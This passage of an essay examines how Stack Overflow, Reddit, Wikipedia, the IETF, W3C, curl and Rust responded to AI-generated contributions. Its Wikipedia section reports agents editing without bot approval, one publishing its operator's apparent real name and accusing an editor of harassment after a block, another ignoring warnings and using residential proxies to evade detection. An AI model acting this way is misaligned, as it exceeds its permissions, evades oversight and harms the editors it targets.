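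Stack Overflow's later decline is even weaker evidence about the policy. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 207,169 new questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. The monthly total had therefore almost halved before anyone could use ChatGPT. Wrongful suspensions may have driven some good contributors away, as the company feared, but generative AI may have done so too. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study that tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months. The study found that those with the highest reputations were disproportionately likely to leave, and that generative AI apparently sped up their exit.

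### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write most of their own rules. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of some of these moderators, found that most had worked out a position on AI-generated content with their members, and that almost all eventually turned it into public rules. Enforcing them was difficult because a chatbot's long-winded text takes longer to read than to produce. Seven moderators relied partly on members to report suspicious posts, which risked false accusations.

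The subreddit r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, did not allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots, as Ho (2025) reported. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich broke that rule to test whether AI could change people's minds. They posted more than a thousand comments. Some were written as if by invented people, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

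Reddit's moderators found out only when the researchers told them, as a planned step in the study. A disclosure rule does little to help moderators catch people who choose not to disclose. A thousand comments over four months, fewer than ten a day, were also too few to attract attention in a community of 3.8 million. Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers spread the comments over dozens of accounts and read them before posting, so the clumsiest ones may never have appeared. Stack Overflow's moderators, by contrast, had noticed their problem because people were posting so many chatbot answers so carelessly.

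On Saturday 26 April 2025, the moderators told their members about what they called an "unauthorized experiment". The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Within days, the university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had carried out the study. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

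The rule was useful once the breach was known, because the moderators could condemn the comments without arguing about whether they were allowed or inventing a standard after the fact. But the moderators could do little to the researchers beyond removing them from the forum. The penalties that mattered to an academic, such as a formal warning and the loss of a publication, depended on the university that had approved the study.

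Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, partly credits moderators with keeping AI-generated content to about 5% on Reddit, compared with perhaps 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert studies online communities and moderates a history subreddit. Such estimates probably miss carefully edited comments like the Zurich researchers', so Reddit's true figure could be higher.

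### The two forums by the six yardsticks

Stack Overflow needs two columns, because the company's instruction replaced the moderators' discretion with a much stricter rule about evidence.

| Yardstick | Stack Overflow's moderators, December 2022 to May 2023 | The company's instruction, May to August 2023 | r/changemyview's disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ban within five days | Six months to intervene, then immediate effect | No action until the researchers came forward |
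| False positives and misses | Unknown; no reliable test of authorship | Few false positives, probably many misses | Missed more than a thousand comments; false positives unknown |
| Consistency | Unexplained differences between countries | Uniform on paper | No comparable cases |
| Acceptance | Strong support in users' votes; unknown among those suspended | A strike | Moderators and Reddit upheld it; the researchers ignored it |
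| Resistance to self-interest | Doubtful | Doubtful | Good, in this one case |
| How long it lasted | Ban still in force; discretion cut back after six months | About two months | Already covered the experiment as written |

The doubts about self-interest apply to both sides at Stack Overflow. Moderators are unpaid, and suspending a suspected chatbot user spared them from reading that person's later answers. Traffic was generally "the company's problem", as Zoe put it, and the company's chief executive had recently announced that about a tenth of its staff were working on generative AI features. Each side therefore preferred the kind of mistake that did it less harm, as the theory of self-interested discretion predicts. Both may also have been sincere, since moderators saw the bad answers every day and staff saw the complaints from people who had lost their accounts.

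The r/changemyview moderators told the subreddit's 3.8 million members about the experiment, even though they had an interest in keeping quiet. Telling members meant admitting that they had overlooked the experiment for months.

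## Why did Wikipedia move from judgement to narrow rules, and then to a ban?

On 6 December 2022, within days of Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT, a Wikipedia editor named Richard Knipel used the chatbot to draft a new article called "Artwork title". No rule forbade this. Volunteers write English Wikipedia's editorial rules by discussing them until they reach consensus. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, does not take part. The volunteers took until August 2025 to agree on a quick way to delete chatbot-written articles, and until March 2026 to ban most AI-generated text from articles.

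### Broad policies without consensus

A 2023 proposal for a Wikipedia policy on large language models would have required editors to check a model's output by hand and disclose which model they had used. Other editors could have removed text that broke these conditions. The proposal was much milder than the later ban, but it never won consensus. Some experienced editors found chatbots useful for starting drafts, and many thought a ban would be too harsh.

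It was also reasonable to think that Wikipedia didn't need an AI policy. The site already required reliable sources and prohibited original research, so an invented citation broke the rules whether a person or a chatbot had invented it. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair AI-generated text, says in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* that existing policies already dealt with many of the problems that led other sites to write new ones. Editors applied these general conduct rules to chatbot text from the start.

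On Wikipedia, as on Stack Overflow, the problem was that chatbot text takes far longer to check than to post. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Before chatbots, people mostly had to write long articles themselves, which limited how much bad text one person could add.

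*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated how common AI text had become, using two detectors set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before the model behind the first ChatGPT. About 5% of some 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 were flagged, or roughly 150, of which up to 30 could be false positives. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because detectors miss some AI text.

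Editors meanwhile agreed on narrower rules. By November 2025, they had one against wholly AI-generated images, one against citing AI-generated text as a source, and one that let them strike out or hide discussion comments obviously written by a chatbot.

### What G15 treats as proof

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a week of discussion. An administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, may delete a page without discussion only in the cases listed in Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion. In August 2025 editors added a criterion called G15, for pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that apparently nobody had properly reviewed. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor explained that people could produce bogus articles quickly, so editors needed a way to delete them "just as quickly".

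G15 is a precommitted rule with unusually narrow triggers. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing describes them as the "most objective and least contestable indications" of AI text. There were originally three:

- "Communication intended for the user", such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Someone writing an encyclopedia article has no reason to type this, and anyone who had read the page before posting it would have taken it out. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports the same reasoning from the people who wrote the criterion.
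- Citations of works that don't exist. Another editor can search for the work and get the same result, so the question doesn't depend on anybody's ear for prose.
- Citations of real but unrelated works. The example in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* is beetle research in an article on computer science. An author who had opened the source would have noticed.

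A page can meet the citation triggers even if no chatbot wrote it. Human hoaxers also invent sources, and honest people mistype links, so an administrator still has to look for the missing work before concluding that it doesn't exist. But a hoaxer's page would deserve deletion too, so a mistake about who wrote the page does little harm if the editor is right about the citations.

When Stack Overflow's owner demanded similar evidence, its moderators went on strike. Wikipedia's volunteers imposed the requirement on themselves, and only for the fastest deletion procedure. If an article merely looked suspicious, they could still nominate it for ordinary deletion and debate it for a week.

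### Why style is not enough

Editors know many other signs of AI writing, including promotional words such as "breathtaking" and overuse of "moreover". *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that, under the speedy-deletion policy, these signs "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for a deletion. Human writing can show the same signs, since people also write promotional prose and models learned to write partly from Wikipedia.

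Human readers are also worse at spotting AI text than they tend to think. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites an experiment in which people did no better than chance. In another, skilled annotators recognised 90% of AI-generated texts and wrongly accused 3.3% of human ones. If such annotators judged 1,000 new articles by style, and chatbots had written 50, they would catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly accuse about 31 of the 950 human authors. Two in five of their accusations would be false. Checking only articles that look odd would lower that share, as on Stack Overflow, but administrators can't assume that everyone is so careful. A high detector score doesn't satisfy G15 either.

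Unlike Stack Overflow's moderators, who keep their list of signs secret, Wikipedia publishes its list, so people who want to pass off chatbot text as human writing can use it to remove the signs. According to the advice page, readers should not treat the signs themselves as the faults to fix, because removing them may only make the deeper problems harder to find.

The people who apply speedy deletion have long known that it can go wrong. Wikipedia's field guide to proper speedy deletion warns that improper deletions damage relations between users and often lead to a formal review, which prolongs the dispute the procedure was supposed to avoid. Wikipedia's page on over-hasty speedy deleters notes that ordinary users can't see the damage because they can't view the deleted page.

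There appears to be no published error rate for G15, or count of the deletions that administrators later reversed. Even a count of reversals would miss newcomers who gave up without appealing. Judging by how the triggers work, false positives are probably few.

The narrow rules miss many AI-written articles. Anyone can avoid G15 by removing the chatbot's opening sentence and confirming that the cited works exist, without checking any of the article's claims. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" because less obvious AI articles stayed up for a week while editors discussed them.

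### From new articles to nearly all article text

On 24 November 2025, editors promoted a one-point guideline on writing Wikipedia articles with large language models, which ruled out using them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It described the models as potentially useful but bad at this task. The guideline didn't cover someone who had a chatbot add five paragraphs to an existing article, and it was unclear whether an article came "from scratch" if its author had supplied an outline. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

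Its replacement, adopted on 20 March 2026, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review any they accept and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions of Wikipedia, under separate guidance. *Wikipedia is shutting the door on AI-written articles* (2026) gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2, and Wikipedia's guideline records no tally. Either count shows overwhelming support among those who took part, but they were a tiny fraction of the site's editors and probably did not include newcomers who depended on chatbots.

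The editors who couldn't agree on mandatory checking in 2023 had now accepted something far stricter. Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told 404 Media that the mood had changed, with "cautious optimism turning to genuine worry". Wikipedia's own newspaper reported the remark in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026). The narrow rules may also have helped bring about the change. They let people who disagreed about AI in general cooperate on cases that nobody defended, such as articles with imaginary sources, and gave them more experience of what chatbots got wrong.

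Strictness also made the rule simpler. Under the 2023 proposal, reviewers would have had to work out whether somebody had really checked a chatbot's text, which usually only that person knows. The ban applies whether or not the text was checked, so reviewers don't have to find out. Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, praised the new guideline to Adair for being simple and clear.

The case for a ban also grew stronger as editors learned that fake citations were only part of the problem. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches newcomers to edit, spent 2025 watching for AI text in its participants' work. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) recounts that Wiki Education's staff initially concentrated on whether citations were real. By January 2026 the organisation was warning that chatbot text often failed verification, meaning the cited source didn't support the sentence. G15 doesn't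 catch this when the source exists and is on the right subject, so somebody has to read the source to find the problem.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans AI text because it "often violates" core policies. The word "often" implies that editors knew the ban would also exclude some good text. Kaplow's reasoning explains why they might accept that loss, since sorting good chatbot text from bad would take more volunteer hours than they have.

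Editors enforcing the ban still have to judge whether a model wrote the text. The guideline as adopted warned that some people naturally write like chatbots, and that sanctions need more evidence than style. It recommended looking at the person's recent edits and at whether the text complied with the core content policies. In doubtful cases, then, editors would ask roughly the same questions they had been asking since 2022.

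### Judging the editor's record

Banning AI text doesn't remove what is already there. If editors find that someone has been pasting in chatbot output for a year, they may have hundreds of contributions to check. As a made-up example, if there were 300 and each took 20 minutes to verify, cleaning up after that one person would take 100 hours.

By June 2026 editors could avoid this. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them assume that a series of contributions breaks the rules once they have determined that the contributor has a history of AI use. They can then undo the changes without reviewing each one, or nominate whole articles for deletion if the contributor was the only significant author.

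Several conditions apply. At least one of the following must be true of the contributor:

- editors have blocked them for AI use;
- they are inactive, meaning they have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days;
- they have disclosed their AI use and agreed to a clean-up;
- a discussion on one of the site's noticeboards has reached consensus that presumptive removal is appropriate.

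If the person is blocked, they must have had enough time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion of the block can be in progress. The contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, other edits that editors have found very likely to be AI-generated. Editors therefore have to work out when the person began using AI. Contributions made before ChatGPT's release are very unlikely to qualify.

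An article nominated this way gets a notice. If nobody removes the notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article. Anyone may object, but they must take responsibility for the text, check all of it against its sources, and rewrite whatever fails. After a deletion, they can ask for the article back on the same terms.

Unlike G15, which applies to a page because of what it contains, presumptive removal depends mainly on who added the text and when. Editors can remove a paragraph with no visible fault because of its author's other paragraphs. If 60 of the 300 contributions in the example were accurate, editors would remove those too, and they would stay out until someone thought each was worth 20 minutes of checking. The procedure shifts the work of checking from those who doubt the text to those who want to keep it.

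The safeguards are sensible but uneven. A blocked editor gets time to appeal, but inactivity is also one of the conditions that permit removal, and someone who is away for two months can't answer an accusation. Requiring a history of AI use protects such people only if editors check that history carefully. Restoring the text, however, requires no proof of who wrote it. An innocent author can get an article back by showing that its sources support it, which is much easier than proving they never used ChatGPT.

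### Newcomers, translators and the wrongly accused

As early as 2023, some supporters of AI on Wikipedia worried that the site was losing its original boldness and resisting change by reflex. Newcomers are the most likely to break the ban without knowing it, because they haven't read the guidelines and may use a chatbot for all their writing. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has helped by warning people when they paste text that contains hidden data from a major chatbot. Warning people before they publish is kinder than deleting their work afterwards, but it doesn't help when somebody has retyped the text or removed the hidden data.

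The ban exempts translators who use a model to bring an article over from another Wikipedia, such as the Portuguese one. But the wording of the exception doesn't cover someone who writes an original article in Portuguese on their own computer and has a chatbot translate it. The guideline is also unclear about how much help non-native speakers may get with their English. It first permitted "refinements" to one's own writing. By 27 March, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), it permitted only "basic copyedits". Supporters of the ban reply that a model asked to polish a sentence can change its meaning so that the source no longer supports it, and that the people least confident in English are the least likely to notice.

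False accusations are a harder problem. The main protection against them is Wikipedia's refusal to punish people on the evidence of style alone, but this protects careful chatbot users as much as people who happen to write like a chatbot.

David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the ban but didn't think it was "strict enough". Barkeep49, another long-standing editor, liked that it still recognised some uses for language models.

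### An agent that had not applied

Two weeks before the ban, editors dealt with an AI agent that was writing Wikipedia articles. Its account, TomWikiAssist, had created several on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March 2026, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. When an editor asked about it, the agent replied that it was an AI and had no approval to run as a bot, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Editors then blocked the account. Sources disagree about the exact date, but it was no later than 12 March, when a post about the block appeared on the agent's blog.

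Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and it requires people to get approval before running one. An approved bot's page names its operator, links to the approval, and includes a request that administrators block the bot if it causes harm. TomWikiAssist had no approval, so administrators could block it without showing that its articles were inaccurate or deciding whether an AI agent could be a good contributor. The November guideline also forbade its new articles, but the bot rule covered its edits to existing ones as well. The agent called the block "Fair" in its own blog post, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

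The dispute continued on the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. Editors asked who ran the agent and why, and one tried to stop it by technical means. The agent posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked someone else to take it to a noticeboard. Editors then removed the agent's access to the talk page. It went on to post about the dispute on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

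The agent's operator played some part in its complaint, though news reports focused on the idea of an aggrieved machine. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, had set the agent to work on Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. The Wikipedian also reports evidence that the operator changed the agent's code during the dispute. This doesn't show who worded the complaint, or whether Jacobs knew about it before it appeared. But because he may have prompted the blog posts, they are weak evidence of what an agent would do without prompting.

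Editors still disagreed about what the bot rule covered. Some argued that the existing prohibition on "bot-like editing" applied to AI agents whatever technology they used. Others replied that editors had written it for fast, high-volume programs, while an agent can work at a human pace. A few suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke, but one editor answered that they would handle the account the same way regardless. The agent had also published what it said was its operator's full name, although Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. Editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct, or whom to hold responsible for the disclosure if it was.

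The case gives some support to the prediction that general conduct rules outlast rules that name a tool. The bot approval requirement was about two decades old and still covered an agent built on a 2026 model, whereas the guideline against writing articles from scratch with language models lasted less than four months. But editors replaced that guideline because it covered too little conduct, not because people had switched to a different technology. G15, which also names language models, was still in force in October 2026. By then its title had changed from "LLM-generated pages without human review" to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", which fits Wikipedia's move to stop accepting AI text on the grounds that a human had reviewed it.

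G15 will stay useful only as long as chatbots keep leaving such obvious traces. The bot rule works only if editors know they are dealing with a bot. TomWikiAssist told them when they asked. Agents were also appearing elsewhere, including on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential proxies to disguise where it was connecting from. They blocked it too, after noticing AI-generated edits across a range of articles. An agent that edited slowly and wrote less recognisable prose would break the same rule, but editors might never have a reason to ask whether it was a bot.

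## What did standards bodies and software maintainers do without an AI rule?

In February 2026, a month before Wikipedia's ban, participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) were still asking whether it had any guidance on AI-generated text. The IETF writes many of the technical standards for email and other internet traffic. Anyone can join its mailing lists or submit an Internet-Draft, a proposal that binds nobody unless the community takes it up. Working groups decide by consensus rather than by vote. Chairs declare a consensus once they think the group has dealt with the objections, so somebody has to read every objection, even those that make no sense. W3C, the web standards body, also seeks consensus through open discussion. Both bodies therefore depend on people being willing to read each other's messages, and chatbots let people write messages with very little effort.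 If 400 subscribers to a list each spend three minutes on a message that someone pasted from a chatbot in ten seconds, they lose 20 hours between them.

### Should the IETF ask authors about AI?

Nick Hilliard started the IETF's discussion on 7 February with a message headed *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, which Moriarty (2026) quoted in a reply. ("Slop" is slang for careless AI-generated material.) Some people seemed to be feeding a working group's messages to a language model and posting its answers as replies. Hilliard didn't mind people using models to overcome poor English, but feared that responding to these pasted answers would eventually burn out the people who wrote their own messages. Hilliard asked whether the IETF had any general guidelines, and Levine (2026) replied that it didn't.

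The IETF did have general rules on disruption. RFC 2418, on working group procedures, and its 2004 amendment, RFC 3934, let a chair warn a disruptive participant and then suspend them from the mailing list for up to 30 days. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the IETF's work, also has a statement on disruptive posting. But "disruptive" is a broad standard, and someone who sends courteous, relevant-looking nonsense isn't an obvious case. Levine conceded that slop wasn't what people in a separate discussion of moderation meant by "disruptive". It was basically the same problem, though, because it got in the way of work, and Levine didn't accept the senders' good intentions as an excuse.

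The IESG had recently made this standard more specific in its *Statement on Clarifying Derivative Works Rights* (2025), warning that chairs might treat it as disruption if people kept adding certain improper copyright notices to their contributions. A similar statement could have covered repeated posting of unchecked chatbot text. But chairs would have struggled to tell whether anyone had checked the text, as would reviewers under Wikipedia's failed 2023 proposal.

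Some participants preferred to ask authors directly. Bob Hinden liked the idea of making people disclose that they had used AI tools to write an Internet-Draft, though probably not an email. Levine expected the worst offenders to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because, for instance, their employer paid them a bonus for publishing an RFC. Brian Carpenter answered that there was "no harm, no shame" in ticking a box, and suggested one for whether the authors had used AI and another for whether they had personally verified its output.

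Michaelson (2026), whose message quotes this exchange, asked what people wanted to happen when someone discovered a breach, perhaps as late as the authors' final check before publication. If they wanted a fixed outcome, such as rejecting the document, they would have to define the breach carefully and probably deal with appeals. Carpenter (2026) replied that an AI's error that survived all of the IETF's reviews was no different from a human error. He only wanted authors to acknowledge their use of AI and check the result before posting.

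A box without a penalty gives people less reason to lie but does little to stop them. A penalty would give them a reason, and the IETF would have to decide whether "AI used" covers a spelling checker or a translation. The second box avoids part of this difficulty, because authors who falsely claim to have checked a draft have misled their readers whatever software they used. An invented reference is fair evidence that they didn't check.

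Levine's prediction has some support from curl, a software project that added a similar question to its form for reporting security flaws. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. But curl was paying for reports at the time and also tried banning people who used AI, so they could lose much more by being honest than an IETF author would.

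Other participants thought that copyright might already rule out AI text in drafts. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that someone who prompts a model has no idea whether its output infringes anybody's rights, which Levine (2026) called "an excellent point". Elsewhere in the thread, one participant thought that declining AI help altogether was the lowest-risk course, while another couldn't see what the IETF could do beyond asking contributors to disclose it. By May, a draft on authorship, *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026), had proposed guidelines for disclosing AI use, which the groups that publish RFCs could apply or replace with their own.

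### A draft by two people who disagreed

Another IETF proposal began as an argument on a mailing list. Chong Feng had described using AI to express ideas worked out independently, and Stephen Farrell had recognised the text as a model's and stopped engaging with it. The two then decided to write about the problem together. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) covers emails, slides and online comments, and includes some sections that each of them wrote alone.

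Farrell lists signs of AI use, such as excessive praise for the previous message, but is more disturbed by the messages' lack of uncertainty. People who use AI don't seem to ask what others mean, perhaps because the model settles on one interpretation and answers that. Readers can't be confident that they are talking to the person who sent the message, so Farrell thinks the only rational response is to ignore it, like spam. Farrell admits this won't work if such messages become common or if people can no longer recognise them.

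Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, uses an AI assistant to pick out relevant discussions. Feng reads the original messages and decides what to think before asking the assistant to draft a reply. Because models tend to turn a firm position into a balanced one, Feng then corrects the draft, sometimes over several rounds, until it matches what Feng meant. This is much more work than pasting an AI's answer, but a recipient can't tell the difference.

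Farrell and Feng still disagree about whether it would be better if AI-assisted messages showed no signs of AI. Their "extremely tentative" advice is that people should form a position before using AI, check that the output reflects it, and be open about how they used the tool. Others should be free to ask a sender about this on the list, as long as they don't do so as an accusation. Farrell and Feng are firmer that the IETF should develop guidelines, because otherwise people may lose confidence in email discussions. They also record other participants' objections that bans wouldn't work and that compulsory declarations might become as common and useless as cookie banners.

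Even this modest advice has no official standing. In late August, the IETF's document tracker listed Farrell and Feng's draft as an individual submission with no area director responsible for it. By early December, the IETF had apparently made no further decision. The draft will expire in February 2027 unless Farrell and Feng renew it.

### The agent in a W3C group

W3C has a more official document, but it doesn't bind anyone either. *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) gives the views of W3C's Advisory Board as of 24 March. The board thinks models can help people write tests, edit their English and find names for new features. Its worries include subtle errors, leaks of confidential information, and what it calls "second-hand burdening", when people automate their arguments and leave everyone else with more to read. The board treats using a model as a personal choice and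 holds people responsible for whatever they produce. The board endorsed the note, but W3C and its member organisations did not.

Two weeks later, W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital credentials such as online proofs of identity, was discussing a specific case. An AI agent had been taking part in the group under its own name while the person behind it stayed hidden. Hardman (2026) called this unethical of the person. The group already had a rule blocking bots from its mailing list, so the chairs could exclude the agent without judging its messages, much as Wikipedia's editors had done with TomWikiAssist.

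On 8 April, Alkhraishi (2026) announced for the chairs that this rule would stay. They were less sure about specifications, the technical documents that the group writes, and offered members three options:

- ban both language models and agents from this work;
- allow both if people disclose them, with a person reviewing and approving all output;
- allow language models with the same human review, but not autonomous agents.

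The chairs also invited other suggestions. All three options kept models and agents off the mailing list, because the chairs saw no reason to read a message that nobody had taken the time to write. But they also noted that many members struggle with English and that models help them. A ban on all use of language models on the list, read literally, would exclude someone like Feng, who puts considerable time into each message.

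The public record doesn't make clear which option the group adopted, if any. The chairs wanted interim rules until W3C's own were "fully implemented", and they linked to the Advisory Board's text as W3C's work on those rules. W3C hasn't endorsed that text, so the interim period could be long.

Hardman thought the decision should depend at least partly on accountability. If a known member uses a model, other members can hold that person responsible in the usual ways, which they can't do when an agent's operator is hidden. A ban on bots doesn't solve this, because the operator can stay anonymous and send another agent. Wikipedia's bot rule at least makes operators identify themselves to get approval.

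### How curl stopped paying for reports

curl's maintainers eventually gave up trying to police AI use and removed a reason for sending bad reports. curl is free software for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*, a post on his blog, that there are perhaps thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to kitchen equipment. In April 2019, the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine security flaws. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. According to Brockmeier, a minor flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000, and Stenberg thought that this was why every report claimed to be critical.

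Chatbots let people try for this money with almost no work. One morning in December 2023, Stenberg received a neatly written report of a flaw, with a proposed fix. He read the code three times without finding the flaw, then questioned the reporter until the afternoon before concluding that the flaw didn't exist. Another report, in May 2025, described an attack on a function that curl didn't contain and included faked output from a debugging tool. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

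The disclosure question was not the only measure that failed. People Stenberg banned for using AI could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped, but not enough. On 31 January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. This was neither a rule about AI nor a judgement of individual cases, and nobody had to work out who had used a chatbot. Stenberg had also considered charging a fee to submit a report, but decided against it because international payments would create more work and the fee would deter some honest reporters.

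By spring the false reports had almost disappeared, but the total number had risen sharply, as daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes.

| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | More than double that of earlier years | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026, after payments ended | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

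Better reports didn't reduce the team's work. For every 100 reports in 2025, the team confirmed fewer than 5 vulnerabilities, which left more than 95 reports of something else. In 2026 reports arrived at double the rate and 15.5% were confirmed, so the same length of time would bring 200 reports, of which 31 would be vulnerabilities and 169 would not. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's reports described an ordinary bug, so many of those 169 would still be useful. The post also describes a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by Anthropic. The team confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected 4.

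It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the payments. In February, Stenberg thought from early figures that it might make little difference. Reports then fell substantially, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, where it hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub lacked features the team needed, and the slop didn't come back. So the change of platform probably hadn't stopped it, and the main remaining explanations are the end of payments and the improvement in AI tools.

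Other projects' experience suggests that the tools mattered more. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trends, and not all of those projects had just ended a bounty. Money doesn't fully explain the original flood of reports either. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to curl rose sharply while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed mostly flat. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its reports had risen by 600%.

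The curl project doesn't seem to have lost many real findings by ending the payments. By May it expected to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before midyear. Some skilled researchers may have left when the money stopped, but their absence would be hard to notice with better AI tools producing so many reports.

Other institutions can copy this approach only if they control the reward. curl could stop offering bounties, but the IETF can't stop an employer from paying a bonus for an RFC. Recognition is also harder to remove than money, because security researchers can still take credit for finding a curl vulnerability, and the project is unlikely to want to hide who found it.

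### Rationing attention

Once the false reports stopped, curl's maintainers had more valid reports than they could handle. They couldn't simply refuse reports made with AI, because many described real flaws that could hurt users. By October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). The team turned to limits that apply regardless of how a report was written.

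The first was a holiday from vulnerability reports. daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept none from 1 July to 3 August, even in an emergency, except through paid support contracts. This was a precommitted rule with a date as its trigger, and Stenberg kept to it, ignoring one report that came by private email. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) recounts that the maintainers felt better almost immediately and that nobody had to register an emergency vulnerability while they were away. But curl's users bore the risk of the break, and Stenberg acknowledged in August that he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited.

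On 26 October, curl also began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, which is why reports of serious flaws stay private. That month, the project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg (2026) explains this limit in his email *Daniel's week*. Reports were arriving at about ten a day when he wrote it, so none of these measures had stopped the flood of reports.

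curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly in their "own human voice". It doesn't forbid them to find the problem with AI. That distinction would also have helped the W3C chairs, whose objection to long, careless messages didn't apply to every use of a model.

### Did waiting for consensus cost more than an early rule?

Nobody has counted the hours that IETF and W3C participants lost to chatbot text, so the harm done by waiting is mostly a guess. The best comparison may be the main code repository of the programming language Rust, where five teams adopted an AI policy in 2026. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, recalls that the problems "grew and grew" until the project had to create dedicated channels and a moderation policy to handle them. Nelson, who wanted a rule and drafted the new policy, thought that these channels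 worked against the project's aim of being open and welcoming, so in Nelson's view waiting did harm beyond taking up reviewers' time.

Rust's eventual rules are more detailed than anything the IETF has considered. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code* requires contributors to find a volunteer reviewer before they write code with a model. They must disclose the model's use in their own words, and they may not use it to write comments or descriptions of their changes. The reviewer requirement is the easiest to enforce because it is clear whether anyone has volunteered. It also makes contributors ask for a reviewer's time before they use that time.

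An early ban would have caused its own problems. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes how opinion at the IETF shifted within two years from a strong presumption against AI, to doubts that anyone could prevent its use, and then to suggestions that careful use might be beneficial overall. A ban from the start of that period would have excluded people who use AI to write in English, and the IETF might already be trying to repeal it. curl's attempt to ban people for using AI would have turned out even worse if it had worked, because nobody would have been left to send the reports the project received in autumn 2026.

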